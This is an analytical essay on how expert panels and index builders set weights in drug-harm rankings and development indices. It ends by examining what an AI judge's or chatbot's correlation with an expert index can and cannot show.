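*The New Zealand drug harms ranking study* (Crossin, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) ranked alcohol first and methamphetamine second. It did not adjust for the number of users, partly because the data were incomplete. The New Zealand Drug Foundation's *Drug harm ranking study reveals alcohol methamphetamine are most harmful in NZ* explains that the panel added criteria for spiritual and intergenerational harm to take better account of a Māori worldview.

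Cocaine's score surprised some readers. The New Zealand researchers explain on the website of Drug Science, as Nutt's committee is now called, that cocaine is scarce and expensive in their country, which affects who uses it and how. The same drug can therefore get different scores in two countries without either panel making a mistake.

Crépault, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Drug harms in Canada*, took the number of users into account on every criterion, so all their scores describe total harm. Alcohol scored highest at 79, followed by tobacco at 45 and non-prescription opioids at 33. The top six drugs matched the top six in a Canadian study that estimated the social costs of drugs in dollars. This is useful support, because the cost study combined different harms using money instead of a panel's weights. The two studies aren't fully independent, though, because one panellist is affiliated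 with the centre that published the cost study.

The first American ranking produced a different result. Broman (2026) describes a two-day workshop where 17 experts scored 19 drugs on 18 criteria. Fentanyl came first with 90 points, followed by methamphetamine (84), crack (83), heroin (82) and alcohol (73). Alcohol's score was almost the same as in Britain, but the two scores aren't comparable because each panel's scale depends on the worst drug on its own list.

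| Panel | Number of users counted in harm to users? | Highest overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2010 | No | Alcohol 72, heroin 55, crack 54 |
| Australia, 2019 | No | Alcohol 77, crystal methamphetamine 66, heroin 58 |
| Australia, second analysis | Yes, by multiplication | Alcohol 100, cigarettes 37, crystal methamphetamine 32 |
| Canada, 2026 | Yes, using survey data and estimates | Alcohol 79, tobacco 45, non-prescription opioids 33 |
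| United States, 2026 | Yes, in discussion | Fentanyl 90, methamphetamine 84, crack 83 |

The American panel also counted the number of users in its scores for harm to users. Some members suggested making this a separate criterion. Lawrence Phillips, the decision analyst who ran the workshop, replied that earlier panels had considered both how severe the harm was and how many people it affected. But Phillips co-wrote the 2010 British paper, which describes the user criteria as showing individual harm, and the Canadian paper, which states that earlier panels left the number of users out of those criteria.

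It's hard to tell how much the number of users affected the American scores. Far more Americans drink or smoke than use crack, yet crack scored 83, alcohol 73 and tobacco 35. In Canada, where the panel worked from survey figures, tobacco came second and powder cocaine scored 19. The opioid crisis and different patterns of drug use may explain some of this contrast. But the American panel discussed the number of users during a workshop, which is much less exact than multiplying by it, and may not have adjusted its scores by much.

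Alcohol ranked lower in the United States than in Britain because the two panels scored the drugs differently, not because they weighted the harms differently. Broman reports that fentanyl would stay first even if the US panel gave no weight to drug-specific mortality, or no weight to any harm to users. In the second case, only harm to others would count, which is where alcohol had its greatest lead in Britain, yet alcohol would remain fifth and the only change among the top seven drugs would be that crack and methamphetamine swapped places.

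In the British ranking, economic cost had 2.5 times the weight of drug-specific mortality, but in the American ranking the two had equal weights of 8.1 points each. This might reflect different values, but it might also reflect fentanyl, which was not on the British list and probably made the swing in mortality larger in the American ranking.

### Weights from German physicians and patients

German researchers collected weights from many people separately, without a workshop. For *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* (Bonnet, Specka and colleagues, 2020), 101 addiction physicians rated drugs on five dimensions of harm, and 36 physicians weighted the dimensions in a second survey. *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments* (Bonnet, Specka and colleagues, 2022) put the same questions to patients in hospital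 for detoxification or rehabilitation. A hundred rated the drugs and 44 gave weights.

The physicians gave the three dimensions of harm to users a total weight of about 69%, and the patients gave them about 74%. The European panel's total for harm to users was 53%, and the British panel's was 46%. The next table applies these four weights to the British scores.

| Drug | 46% (British panel) | 53% (European panel) | 69% (German physicians) | 74% (German patients) |
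|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | 70 | 65 | 64 |
| Heroin | 55 | 57 | 63 | 65 |
| Crack | 54 | 57 | 65 | 68 |

With the European panel's weight, heroin and crack tie for second place. With the German physicians' weight, alcohol and crack tie for first, and the patients' weight completely reverses the British order. Two groups with close knowledge of addiction chose weights on harm to users at or above the nearly 70% that looked extreme when Nutt and colleagues reported it.

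The comparison is approximate because the Germans divided up importance among the dimensions instead of comparing swings on the British scales. They might have answered differently if they had seen what each swing involved. The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. The patients' weights for psychological harm to users, for example, had a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 13 points.

Weights made much less difference to the Germans' own rankings. The physicians put crack first, methamphetamine second, heroin third and alcohol fourth. When Bonnet and colleagues replaced the physicians' weights with the European panel's, the ranking stayed very similar. In the published ranks, crack and methamphetamine were both above alcohol on all five dimensions, so no weights on those dimensions could put alcohol higher than third.

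Bonnet and colleagues found no significant difference between patients' and physicians' ratings of the overall harm of heroin, cocaine, alcohol, nicotine or cannabis. Patients rated methadone as more harmful than physicians did, perhaps because physicians know it mainly as a treatment for heroin addiction.

### Correlations between panels

Researchers often cite the correlations between panels as evidence that the rankings are valid. The next table lists the published correlations and any authors each pair of studies shares. All are Pearson correlations except the German one, which compares ranks, and the one for the 2007 British and Dutch studies, whose type is not stated.

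| Comparison | Correlation | Shared authors |
|---|---|---|
| Britain 2007 and Britain 2010 | 0.70 | Nutt, King |
| Britain 2007 and Netherlands 2010 | 0.87 | None |
| Britain 2010 and Netherlands 2010 | 0.80 for harm to individuals, 0.84 for harm to the population | None |
| European panel 2015 and German physicians 2020 | 0.73 | None |
| United States 2026 and Britain 2010 | 0.87 | Phillips |
| United States 2026 and European panel 2015 | 0.85 | Phillips |
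| United States 2026 and Australia 2019 | 0.89 | None |
| United States 2026 and New Zealand 2023 | 0.72 | None |

The two British studies agree with each other less closely than most of the others do, even though Nutt led both. Nutt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the 2007 panel used a coarse four-point scale and equal weights. They also suggest that the correlation with the Dutch ranking was higher because the Dutch scores were more spread out. Pearson correlations depend heavily on extreme scores, so a few drugs scoring far above the rest can produce a high correlation even when the order of the others is uncertain.

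The American and British rankings show that a high correlation can hide large disagreements. The two panels scored 14 of the same drugs, which form 91 pairs. Both rankings put 77 of those pairs in the same order, 12 are reversed, and two are tied in the British ranking. The top four drugs in the British ranking were alcohol, heroin, crack and methamphetamine, in that order, and the American ranking put those four in the reverse order. A system that reproduced the British scores exactly would correlate with the American scores at 0.87 and still disagree with the American ranking on every pair among those four.

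Some of those reversals are minor, since the American scores for methamphetamine, crack and heroin are within two points of one another. Alcohol is another nine points behind. Broman argues that the correlations are evidence that the findings, which now include the judgements of more than 100 experts, are valid. The correlations support the broad division between drugs such as heroin and crack at the top and drugs such as LSD and mushrooms at the bottom, but they are weaker support for the order at the top, where the panels disagree.

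The panels are also less independent than their number suggests. Nutt co-authored both British studies and the European, Australian, New Zealand and Canadian ones. He also helped run the Australian workshop, although Bonomo and colleagues note that the facilitators took no part in the scoring. Phillips co-authored the 2010 British study and the European, Canadian and American ones. Two other decision analysts, Paul Gordon and Patrick Sharry, helped run the Australian workshop and co-authored the New Zealand study. Näslund and colleagues note that one senior author took part in all five panels they compared, and they think this probably made the results more consistent.

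Shared authors can't explain all of the agreement. The American and Australian rankings have the highest correlation in the table, and those two studies have no author in common. But they did share a method, in which both started from the British criteria, scored drugs relative to the worst one, used swing weighting and settled disagreements in a workshop. A mistake built into that method, such as mixing harm per user with total harm, could appear in several rankings and raise the correlations between them.

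## Whether any set of weights can be the correct one

The British drug panel checked some of its scores against death records but accepted that no data could check its weights in the same way. Correct weights may exist but be hard to find, or there may be no such thing. People who build and criticise composite indices hold four broad positions on this. On the measurement view, an index estimates a real quantity, and some weights estimate it better than others. On the constructed view, the weights help to define the quantity, so they can't misestimate it. On the value-judgement view, weights express what matters and to whom. On the practical view, an index is an aid to making decisions, and people should judge its weights by how well the index helps them decide.

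### Weights as estimates of a hidden quantity

The measurement view suits thermometers. A patient has a true temperature, which produces every reading, and each thermometer adds some error. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues write this kind of model, called a reflective model, as

xₖ = λₖη + εₖ

where η is the hidden quantity, xₖ is reading k, λₖ is how strongly that reading responds to η, and εₖ is the error.

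Suppose three thermometers all respond fully to temperature (λ = 1) and have independent errors with variances of 1, 1 and 4. The most accurate weighted average weights each thermometer in proportion to 1 divided by its error variance, so the weights are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. The error variance of this average is 0.44, compared with 0.67 for equal weights, so equal weights are less accurate here whatever anyone's values are.

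An analyst can find these weights without knowing anyone's true temperature, because the thermometer that agrees least with the others has the most error. If true temperatures have a variance of 4 across patients, the two good thermometers correlate with each other at 4/5, or 0.80, but each correlates with the bad one at only 4/√(5 × 8), or 0.63.

Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, explains how the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which rate about 200 countries on matters such as corruption and the rule of law, get their weights. Their builders treat each source as a noisy reading of a country's true quality of governance and give more weight to sources that correlate with one another. This works only if the sources' errors are independent. If two sources rely on the same newspaper, they will share its errors, and the model will count their agreement as accuracy. Høyland,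 Moene and Willumsen partly fixed this by allowing errors to correlate within groups of related indicators.

They also used such a model to put margins of error on ranks in the World Bank's Doing Business index, which compared how easy it was to run a business in different countries. Saudi Arabia ranked 23rd, but the 95% interval for its rank ran from 12th to 63rd. Such an interval makes sense only if the country has a true rank for the index to estimate.

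Ravallion accepts the method only where all the criteria are proxies for the same thing. Mortality and economic cost are not proxies for a single underlying harm. In the invented drug table, substance A scores 100 on mortality and 20 on cost. This difference does not mean that either criterion is a faulty measure of harm.

Weights can also be right or wrong if an index is meant to predict something measurable. The Doing Business index rests on the belief that excessive regulation holds back investment, so Ravallion suggests regressing investment on the index's components to guide the weights. Other researchers regress people's reported life satisfaction on their health, income and work, and use the coefficients as weights. But Decancq and Lugo (2008) point out in *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation* that if life satisfaction measured wellbeing adequately,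 there would be no need for an index. If it doesn't, the coefficients show what predicts satisfaction, which may differ from what matters for wellbeing.

### Weights as part of a definition

In a formative model, the criteria make up the quantity:

η = Σ γₖxₖ + ζ

Here γₖ is the coefficient on criterion k, and ζ covers whatever the criteria leave out. A published index has no ζ, so its score is the weighted sum alone. Two panels that weight mortality differently therefore measure different quantities, though both call theirs "harm", and neither has made an estimation error.

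Data can't show which of the two models applies. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues call their choice of a formative model conceptual and note that the distinction doesn't imply anything about whether the criteria correlate. Deaths and hospital admissions may rise and fall together across drugs even if no hidden "harm" causes both.

One index can contain both models. When several V-Dem experts rate the same country's media, they are all estimating the same thing. But how much media bias counts towards electoral democracy is part of what the index's designers mean by democracy.

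Weights are open to criticism even on the constructed view, where people can define a term as they like. "Harm" and "development" had meanings before anyone built an index of them, and a definition can fit those meanings badly. Some indices have no clear meaning to fit. In 2010, *Newsweek* ranked Finland first among the world's "best countries". Ravallion, an Australian, felt he should be pleased that Australia came fourth but had little idea what that meant.

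A good way to test the fit is to work out the tradeoffs an index implies. Ravallion did this for the 2010 Human Development Index. One more year of life expectancy offset a fall in annual income per head of almost $9,000 in the richest countries and about 50 cents in Zimbabwe. A policy that lengthened lives in Zimbabwe by a year and cost each person a dollar of annual income would have lowered the country's score.

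Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, who worked on the 2010 report, objected that the index is not a complete measure of welfare, so its tradeoffs shouldn't be read as values. Ravallion replied that the tradeoffs still show how much weight the index gives one thing relative to another. This seems right, because one can doubt that an index of human development should value a year of life at 50 cents without having a complete theory of welfare.

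The equal weights produced this result only when combined with the geometric mean and the income scale. Checking tradeoffs can rule out some combinations of weights and formula, but many will pass, and the constructed view gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

### Weights as value judgements

David Hume argued that facts alone can't establish what ought to be, and Decancq and Lugo apply his argument to weights that come only from patterns in the data. How health and income vary across a population can't show how much health matters compared with income. Weights based on someone's values avoid this problem but raise the question of whose values to use. People disagree about what makes a good life, so using any single set of weights means judging some of them by values they don't hold, which Decancq and Lugo call paternalism.

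The tradeoffs can be very hard to accept once spelled out. The Multidimensional Poverty Index counts deprivations in health, education and living standards. Ravallion points out that its weights make preventing a child's death equivalent to relieving a household of three deprivations together: a dirt floor, cooking with wood, and having no radio, television, telephone, bicycle or car. The best weights may also vary with people's circumstances, since access to a school matters more to a household with children.

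Amartya Sen, the economist who helped to create the Human Development Index (HDI), rejects any "value-neutral engineering solution" in *A Decade of Human Development* (2000). He argues that weights are ultimately a matter for social choice, informed by public discussion. Yet Ravallion notes that the index's weights on health, education and income had not changed in 20 years, and he finds it "hard to believe that the HDI got it right first go".

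Another option is to let readers set their own weights, as the OECD's Better Life Index does on its website. When Ravallion tried different weights on *Newsweek*'s ranking, putting all the weight on health moved Finland from first to 17th, and putting it all on economic dynamism moved China from 66th to 13th. These weights are extreme, but they show how much of a ranking depends on priorities that readers may not share.

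Even if weights are value judgements, some can be worse than others, because a person's values can rest on a factual mistake or conflict with their other judgements. It also doesn't follow that no set is correct. Someone who believes that moral questions have true answers can think that one tradeoff between deaths and money is correct, but they have no record to check it against and have to argue for it as they would for any other moral claim.

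### Weights as aids to a decision

Mahbub ul Haq, who launched the Human Development Reports, had a practical aim. He told Amartya Sen that the world needed "something as vulgar as GDP" but concerned with human life, according to Harvard Magazine's *Amartya Sen proposes a measure of poverty that looks beyond income*. Sen found a single number coarse and came to describe the Human Development Index as an appetizer for the report's many tables. In a 2000 article, he called such indices useful for "rough and ready work" and warned against concentrating on them too much.

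An index used mainly to draw attention to neglected problems may not need precise weights. Saltelli (2007), in *Composite Indicators between Analysis and Advocacy*, places such indices between analysis and advocacy. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Fallacies of rankings and ratings*, add quality as a third dimension and note that the three are not independent.

When money depends on an index, two sets of weights that would produce nearly the same league table can lead to very different payments. The World Bank allocates its cheapest loans using ratings of each country's policies and institutions. At the time of Ravallion's article, governance had a weight of 0.68, and three other groups of ratings shared 0.24. The resulting index correlated at 0.96 with an equally weighted one. But under the Bank's formula, each 1% rise in the index raised the allocation per head by about 5%, so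 a country that scored 4% higher got about 22% more. Ravallion estimated that the heavier weight on governance raised the allocation by at least 20% for 16 of the 77 countries and cut it by at least 20% for another 15.

Publishing a ranking can also change what governments do. A cabinet minister in a developing country told Ravallion that the president had demanded a quick improvement in the country's Doing Business rank. The minister achieved it with a few simple legal changes but admitted they probably wouldn't help the country's development. On the practical view, this counts against the index even if its builders chose the weights carefully.

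A cautious user might prefer not to combine the criteria at all. In 2009, a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi listed eight dimensions of wellbeing that people should consider together. Ravallion borrows the commission's phrase "large and eclectic dashboard" to explain why people find a single number appealing. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues report that a United Nations expert group faced the same choice in 2026 and presented a dashboard instead of an index.

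The practical view narrows the choice of weights, because weights that suit a public campaign may not suit a budget. But someone still has to decide which results count as good. A governance weight of 0.68 makes sense for a lender that wants to reward good government, and less sense for one that wants to reach the poorest people however they are governed.

### The case for deferring to expert weights

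Even if no weights are provably correct, an expert panel's weights might deserve more trust than anyone else's. The argument for deferring to the panel assumes that experts know the facts, that comparing different kinds of harm or benefit is itself a form of expertise, and that the panel speaks for the people affected.

Experts usually know more of the facts, though they don't always agree on them. The World Bank and the African Development Bank had their own experts answer the same questionnaire about African countries. Their governance ratings correlated at only 0.67 for 2005 and 0.87 for 2009. The main objection to relying on experts' greater knowledge is Hume's, that facts alone don't settle what we should value. Someone can know how many people a drug kills without knowing how much money should offset a death. A defender of the panel can reply that swing weights also depend on facts.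 For example, someone who doesn't know what usually happens to people who lose their homes may give housing too little weight. This is a good reason to consult experts before setting weights, but two fully informed people can still want different ones.

The second premise is a stronger claim. A doctor who has treated both addiction and brain injury has had to compare them many times, while most people have never tried. But we usually recognise expertise by its results. We can check a forecast of rain against the next day's weather, whereas no event shows that a panel gave dependence too much weight. Decancq and Lugo quote the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who finds little in philosophy or economics to guide such tradeoffs.

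Defenders could point to agreement among experts instead. In a study that Decancq and Lugo describe, 400 German experts from very different social backgrounds divided points among indicators of air pollution and gave very consistent answers. Their agreement might reflect skill, but it might also reflect values that German environmental experts share. A better reply is that practice helps people notice what their weights imply. An experienced analyst might have caught the 50-cent value for a year of life before publication. Though this skill helps people apply their values consistently, it doesn't show that experts' values are better than other people's.

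Decancq and Lugo warn that the selection of experts may be biased, and that even a fairly selected panel may be unrepresentative of the population. Organisers can respond by choosing a broader panel or by asking the public. In a Maldives survey, randomly chosen people ranked aspects of living standards by importance, and de Kruijk and Rutten turned the average results into weights. A Belgian study found that people could distinguish reasonably well between what they had and what others needed, which eases the worry that they simply call whatever they own important.

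This reply undermines the case for deferring to experts, because a random sample of the public represents people better than a panel of specialists does. A more specialised panel strengthens the first premise but weakens the third. It would make more sense for experts to describe what each swing involves and for the people affected to decide how much it matters.

Deferring to a panel's weights can still be reasonable. A person with no settled view may borrow the weights of a panel whose values seem similar to their own. A government that needs a ranking soon may adopt a panel's weights because everyone accepted the procedure in advance. Their acceptance gives the weights authority, like that of a court's ruling, but doesn't show that they are correct.

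### Averaging opposed views

Suppose half of a panel gives mortality a weight of 0.9 and economic cost a weight of 0.1, and the other half reverses those weights. The average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which nobody on the panel thinks are correct. The next table applies all three sets of weights to three invented drugs.

| Drug | Mortality | Economic cost | First half's index | Second half's index | Index with average weights |
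|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Q | 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| R | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The averaged index ranks R as the most harmful drug, although every member of the panel ranked it second. A reader who saw only the published weights might conclude that the experts consider the two criteria equally important, when each expert thinks one matters nine times as much as the other.

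The median has a different problem, which is that one expert can change it greatly when the panel is almost evenly split. Mascherini and Hoskins used medians to combine the weights of 27 experts for an index of active citizenship. On a panel of that size, if 14 experts gave mortality a weight of 0.9 and 13 gave it 0.1, the median would be 0.9. If one of the 14 changed sides, the median would drop to 0.1, while the mean would only move from 0.51 to 0.49.

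Averaging is easiest to defend when the experts are estimating a fact. If the weights have a true value, as those of the thermometers do, the average's squared error is always smaller than the experts' mean squared error, by the variance of their answers. Suppose the true weight on mortality is 0.9. The half of the experts who answered 0.9 have a squared error of 0, and the half who answered 0.1 have a squared error of 0.64, for a mean of 0.32. The average answer of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.16. But such a sharp split would suggest that one side had misread the question, and the organisers should check whether it had before averaging.

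When the experts disagree about values, there is no true weight for their average to approach, but the average can still be a fair compromise. Suppose a government can act against only one drug. Acting against P would satisfy half of the panel and seem nearly pointless to the other half, while both halves think R is a fairly serious problem. Treating the members as equals is a good reason to choose R, provided the government presents the choice as a compromise between two views and publishes both.

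Decancq and Lugo cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining individual judgements into a collective one can meet a certain set of reasonable conditions. His theorem covers methods that use only each person's ranking. Averaging weights uses more information, but it assumes that a weight of 0.9 means the same thing from every expert, and one expert may use extreme numbers more freely than another.

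### Whether equal weights are neutral

The average in this example happens to be a set of equal weights, which some index builders choose because they don't want to take sides. Mayer and Jencks, who weighted ten kinds of hardship equally, said they would ideally have used the priorities of legislators and the public but had no reliable basis for doing so. Decancq and Lugo (2008) call this reasoning a fallacy and conclude that equal weights are "in no sense neutral". Equal weights imply particular tradeoffs, as any others do, and give a weight of zero to everything the builders left out.

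A more careful defence of equal weights is that they could be the best guess for someone who has no reason to favour any criterion. That person might treat every set of weights as equally likely, and the average of all those sets gives each criterion the same weight.

But the tradeoffs behind that guess depend on the scales. In the earlier swing weighting example, equal weights make one extra death per 10,000 users as bad as €100 of extra cost per user if the cost scale ends at €1,000, but as bad as €200 if it ends at €2,000. Two builders could both claim to be neutral even though one counts a death as twice as bad as the other does.

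Equal weights have one practical advantage because a builder can't adjust them to favour a particular country or drug, though the choice of criteria still leaves plenty of room for that. Where information about people's preferences exists, it makes sense to use it. Decerf (2024), in *Multidimensional Well-Being Measurement Practices*, suggests replacing the equal weights in global poverty indices with weights based on such information.

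Informed people may also choose equal weights. Chowdhury and Squire asked development researchers around the world to weight the components of the Human Development Index from 0 to 10, and the average weights did not differ significantly from equal weighting. This gives the index's weights some support beyond not knowing which weights are right. But an even average can hide opposed views, as it does in the panel above. The respondents were also rating how important each component is, not how much of one they would trade for another.

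## What agreement with an index can and cannot show

If a chatbot's drug ratings correlate at 0.9 with an expert index, a reader who assumes the index is right may conclude that the chatbot judges drugs well. Näslund and colleagues warned against drawing this conclusion from ChatGPT's similarity to the drug panels. But Narayanan (2026) points out in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that people often read a correlation with human ratings this way.

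The argument can fail at each step. The index may be wrong, or right only for people who share its weights. The correlation may hide large differences between systems, and a system can agree with an index without having judged anything.

### Whether the index is right

Researchers can check some of an index's scores against records, but not its weights. Someone who accepts the scores but rejects the weights has no reason to want a system that reproduces the overall ranking.

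Averaging many experts' answers reduces their random errors but doesn't guarantee that an index is right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) notes that it remains unclear how far the average is from the truth. Agreement among the experts doesn't guarantee that the index is right either. Narayanan compared an AI judge with a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks. Both panels had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The judge's correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

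Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. The judge wasn't too weak to follow them either, since the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, and a judge 64 times larger than the smallest one tested still didn't match those ratings. The crowdworkers' ratings depended on the article being summarized but not on the system that wrote the summary, whereas the experts' ratings did depend on the system.

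That is a good reason to prefer the experts if the aim is to compare summarisation systems. But Narayanan concludes only that the panels aren't interchangeable, not that either is right. A researcher with only one panel would have found consistent ratings and no sign of a problem, and reported that the judge was good or useless depending on which panel it was.

### Many routes to the same correlation

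Even when everyone accepts the index, a correlation with it doesn't show how a system arrived at its scores. The Pearson correlation is a rescaled covariance, and the covariance of anything with a sum is the sum of its covariances with the parts. For a linear index I and a system's overall scores Y,

Cov(Y, I) = Cov(Y, Σ wₖxₖ) = Σ wₖ Cov(Y, xₖ)

The system's covariance with the index is the weighted sum of its covariances with the criteria, and many combinations of those covariances give the same total. For example, if an index gives deaths and economic cost a weight of 0.5 each, and the two are standardised and uncorrelated, the index has a standard deviation of √0.5, or 0.71. A system that correlates at r₁ with deaths and r₂ with cost then has a correlation of (0.5r₁ + 0.5r₂) / 0.71 with the index. The table applies this formula to three imaginary systems. Its last column uses a second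 index, which gives deaths a weight of 0.2 and cost a weight of 0.8.

| What the system follows | Correlation with deaths | Correlation with cost | Correlation with the equal-weight index | Correlation with the second index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria, loosely | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Deaths alone | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Deaths closely, and cost slightly in reverse | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

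All three systems agree equally well with the first index, although one ignores cost and another tends to rate costly drugs as less harmful. A researcher who used only that index would have no reason to prefer one system over the others. Someone who cares mostly about cost would find the first system moderately useful and the other two nearly worthless.

If the panel published its criterion scores, a researcher can avoid this by reporting the system's correlation with each criterion. Readers could then use the same formula and the correlations between the criteria to calculate the system's agreement with an index that uses any weights they prefer.

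### A difference in values and a mistake of fact

A system can disagree with an index because it weights the criteria differently or because it has a score wrong. The next example has four items and two criteria, which the reference weights equally. System A has every score right but weights the criteria 0.8 and 0.2. System B uses the reference's equal weights but gives item P a score of 80 instead of 100 on the second criterion.

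| Item | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Reference | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 100 | 80 | 68 | 70 |
| Q | 80 | 70 | 75 | 78 | 75 |
| R | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| S | 20 | 30 | 25 | 22 | 25 |

The reference ranks the items P, Q, R, S, and both systems rank them Q, P, R, S, so each system has a Spearman correlation of 0.8 and a Kendall's tau of 0.67 with the reference. Their Pearson correlations with the reference are almost the same, at 0.97 for A and 0.98 for B.

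Yet the two disagreements have different causes. Anyone who gives the first criterion a weight above 0.6 should put Q first, so System A's ranking is correct for them. System B's ranking follows from a false belief about P, which better data could correct. If the criteria were deaths and cost, a government that used System B would underestimate P's cost, while one that used System A would have the facts right and might only need to change the weights.

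A researcher might estimate each system's weights by regressing its overall scores on the true criterion scores, but this can make a scoring mistake look like a difference in values. For System A, the regression gives the correct weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For System B, it gives 0.65 and 0.27, although B weights the criteria equally. P stands out for its high score on the second criterion, so when B underestimates that score, it appears to give the criterion less weight. Asking each system to score the criteria separately would avoid this confusion, because A would give P's second score as 100 and B would give it as 80.

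Two departures can also cancel out. Suppose System C makes the same mistake about P as System B and weights the criteria 0.3 and 0.7. Its overall scores are 74, 73, 50 and 27, so it reproduces the reference ranking, and its Pearson correlation is above 0.99. It agrees with the reference better than A or B does on every measure, even though it is wrong about P and uses different weights.

Changing the reference can also hide a mistake. If the panel had chosen weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its ranking would have been Q, P, R, S, and System B would have matched it perfectly and still been wrong about P.

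Some pairs are more informative than others. P and Q both score higher than R on every criterion, and R scores higher than S on every criterion, so no weights can reverse five of the six pairs. Any system with the right scores orders those five correctly, so its tau can't fall below 0.67 whatever its weights. If a system ranked S above R, different weights couldn't explain it. The system would have to have a wrong score, other criteria or another kind of formula.

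Researchers could therefore report agreement separately for the pairs of countries that no weights can reverse and for the rest. In the Human Development Index for 2004, no weights could reverse 69.8% of all pairs. A system that knew every country's scores would have a tau of at least 2 × 0.698 − 1, or 0.40, even if it used weights that nobody would defend. A tau of 0.5 might show little about whether the system shares the index builders' priorities, even though it would sound like moderate agreement with them.

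A system may also match a reference without using the criteria behind it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) disputes the common assumption that agreement with trusted labels is evidence of valid judgement. In five public datasets, methods that were blind to the quality the labels were supposed to record still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. In a drug study, the equivalent would be a chatbot that ranks drugs by how alarming their news coverage is. Its agreement with the index might be high for well-known drugs but much lower for a new one that newspapers haven't covered.

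### Agreement with a rival index

Readers who prefer another panel's weights need to know how well the system agrees with that panel's index. The system's correlation with the reference index, r, and the reference index's correlation with the other panel's index, s, limit how high or low the system's correlation with the other panel's index can be, but they don't generally determine it.

To see by how much, standardise all three sets of scores. Then split the system's scores, Y, and the rival index, J, into a part that follows the reference, I, and a remainder:

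Y = rI + √(1 − r²) U

J = sI + √(1 − s²) V

The remainders U and V are standardised and uncorrelated with I. Multiplying the two lines and averaging over the items gives

corr(Y, J) = rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) × corr(U, V)

The last correlation can be anything from −1 to 1, so the system's correlation with the rival lies within rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)). *When is correlation transitive* gives this proof and shows that both ends of the range are possible. It also shows that if nothing else connects the system to the rival, the correlation averages rs.

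The next table shows the range for a system that correlates at 0.9 with the reference.

| Correlation between reference and rival | Lowest possible | If the remainders are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

The two British drug rankings correlated at 0.70. If a chatbot's ranking correlated at 0.9 with one of them, its correlation with the other could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.94, provided all three rankings covered the same drugs.

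Ordinary weights can produce results close to either end of that range. Suppose deaths and cost are again standardised and uncorrelated, the reference weights them equally, and the rival counts only cost. The two indices correlate at 0.71. A system that weights deaths 0.74 and cost 0.26 correlates at 0.90 with the reference but only 0.33 with the rival. Swapping its two weights leaves the correlation with the reference at 0.90 and raises the one with the rival to 0.94. The first system gives cost less weight than the reference does, while the second gives it more, as the rival does. Correlation with the reference alone can't show this difference.

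Many published correlations are well below 0.9. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that compared AI judges with experts and found correlations of 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. If a system correlates at 0.69 with one index and that index correlates at 0.70 with another, the system's correlation with the second can be anywhere from −0.03 to almost 1, so it may not even be positive.

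Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a third of a given strength. If a system correlates at 0.9 with the reference index, the reference and rival indices must correlate at 0.94 or more to guarantee that the system correlates at 0.7 or more with the rival. Few of the drug panels come close to that.

The bound is most useful when a study reports only a correlation. If the researchers also publish the system's scores, anyone can calculate its agreement with a rival index directly. The bound assumes that all three correlations cover the same items, so it doesn't apply if the system rated ten drugs and the correlation between the panels covers a different set of 14.

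### Whether disagreement among experts sets a ceiling

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), writing in *FUSE* about an AI judge that scores how dangerous other AI models are, claim that "a judge cannot track expert consensus more closely than the experts track each other". Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 test conversations for how well models resisted misuse and 50 answers for how harmful they were. The experts' agreement with one another, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for harm. The judge's Spearman correlations with the experts' average were 0.78 and 0.63.

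The judge stayed below the supposed ceiling in this study, but a system can exceed it. Each expert's score contains some random error. The difference between two experts' scores includes both of their errors, but averaging many experts' scores largely cancels the errors out. A system without such errors can therefore be closer to the average than the experts are to one another.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the real limit. Treat each expert's score as a true score plus an independent error. The reliability of the average, R, is the share of its variance that comes from true scores. If k experts correlate with one another at ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives

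R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A system that gave every true score exactly would correlate with the experts' average at √R, where R is the reliability of that average. For six experts whose scores correlate at ρ = 0.5, R is 3/3.5, or 0.86, so the maximum correlation is about 0.93. Uto also calculates the correlation for a system with as much error as one expert, √(ρR), which is 0.65 here. A system that correlates with the six experts' average at 0.80 therefore agrees with it more closely than a typical seventh expert would, but is still well below the maximum.

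Using more experts raises the ceiling on agreement, even if any two of them barely agree. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and a single rating had an estimated reliability of 0.138. The ceiling was 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.78 with ten.

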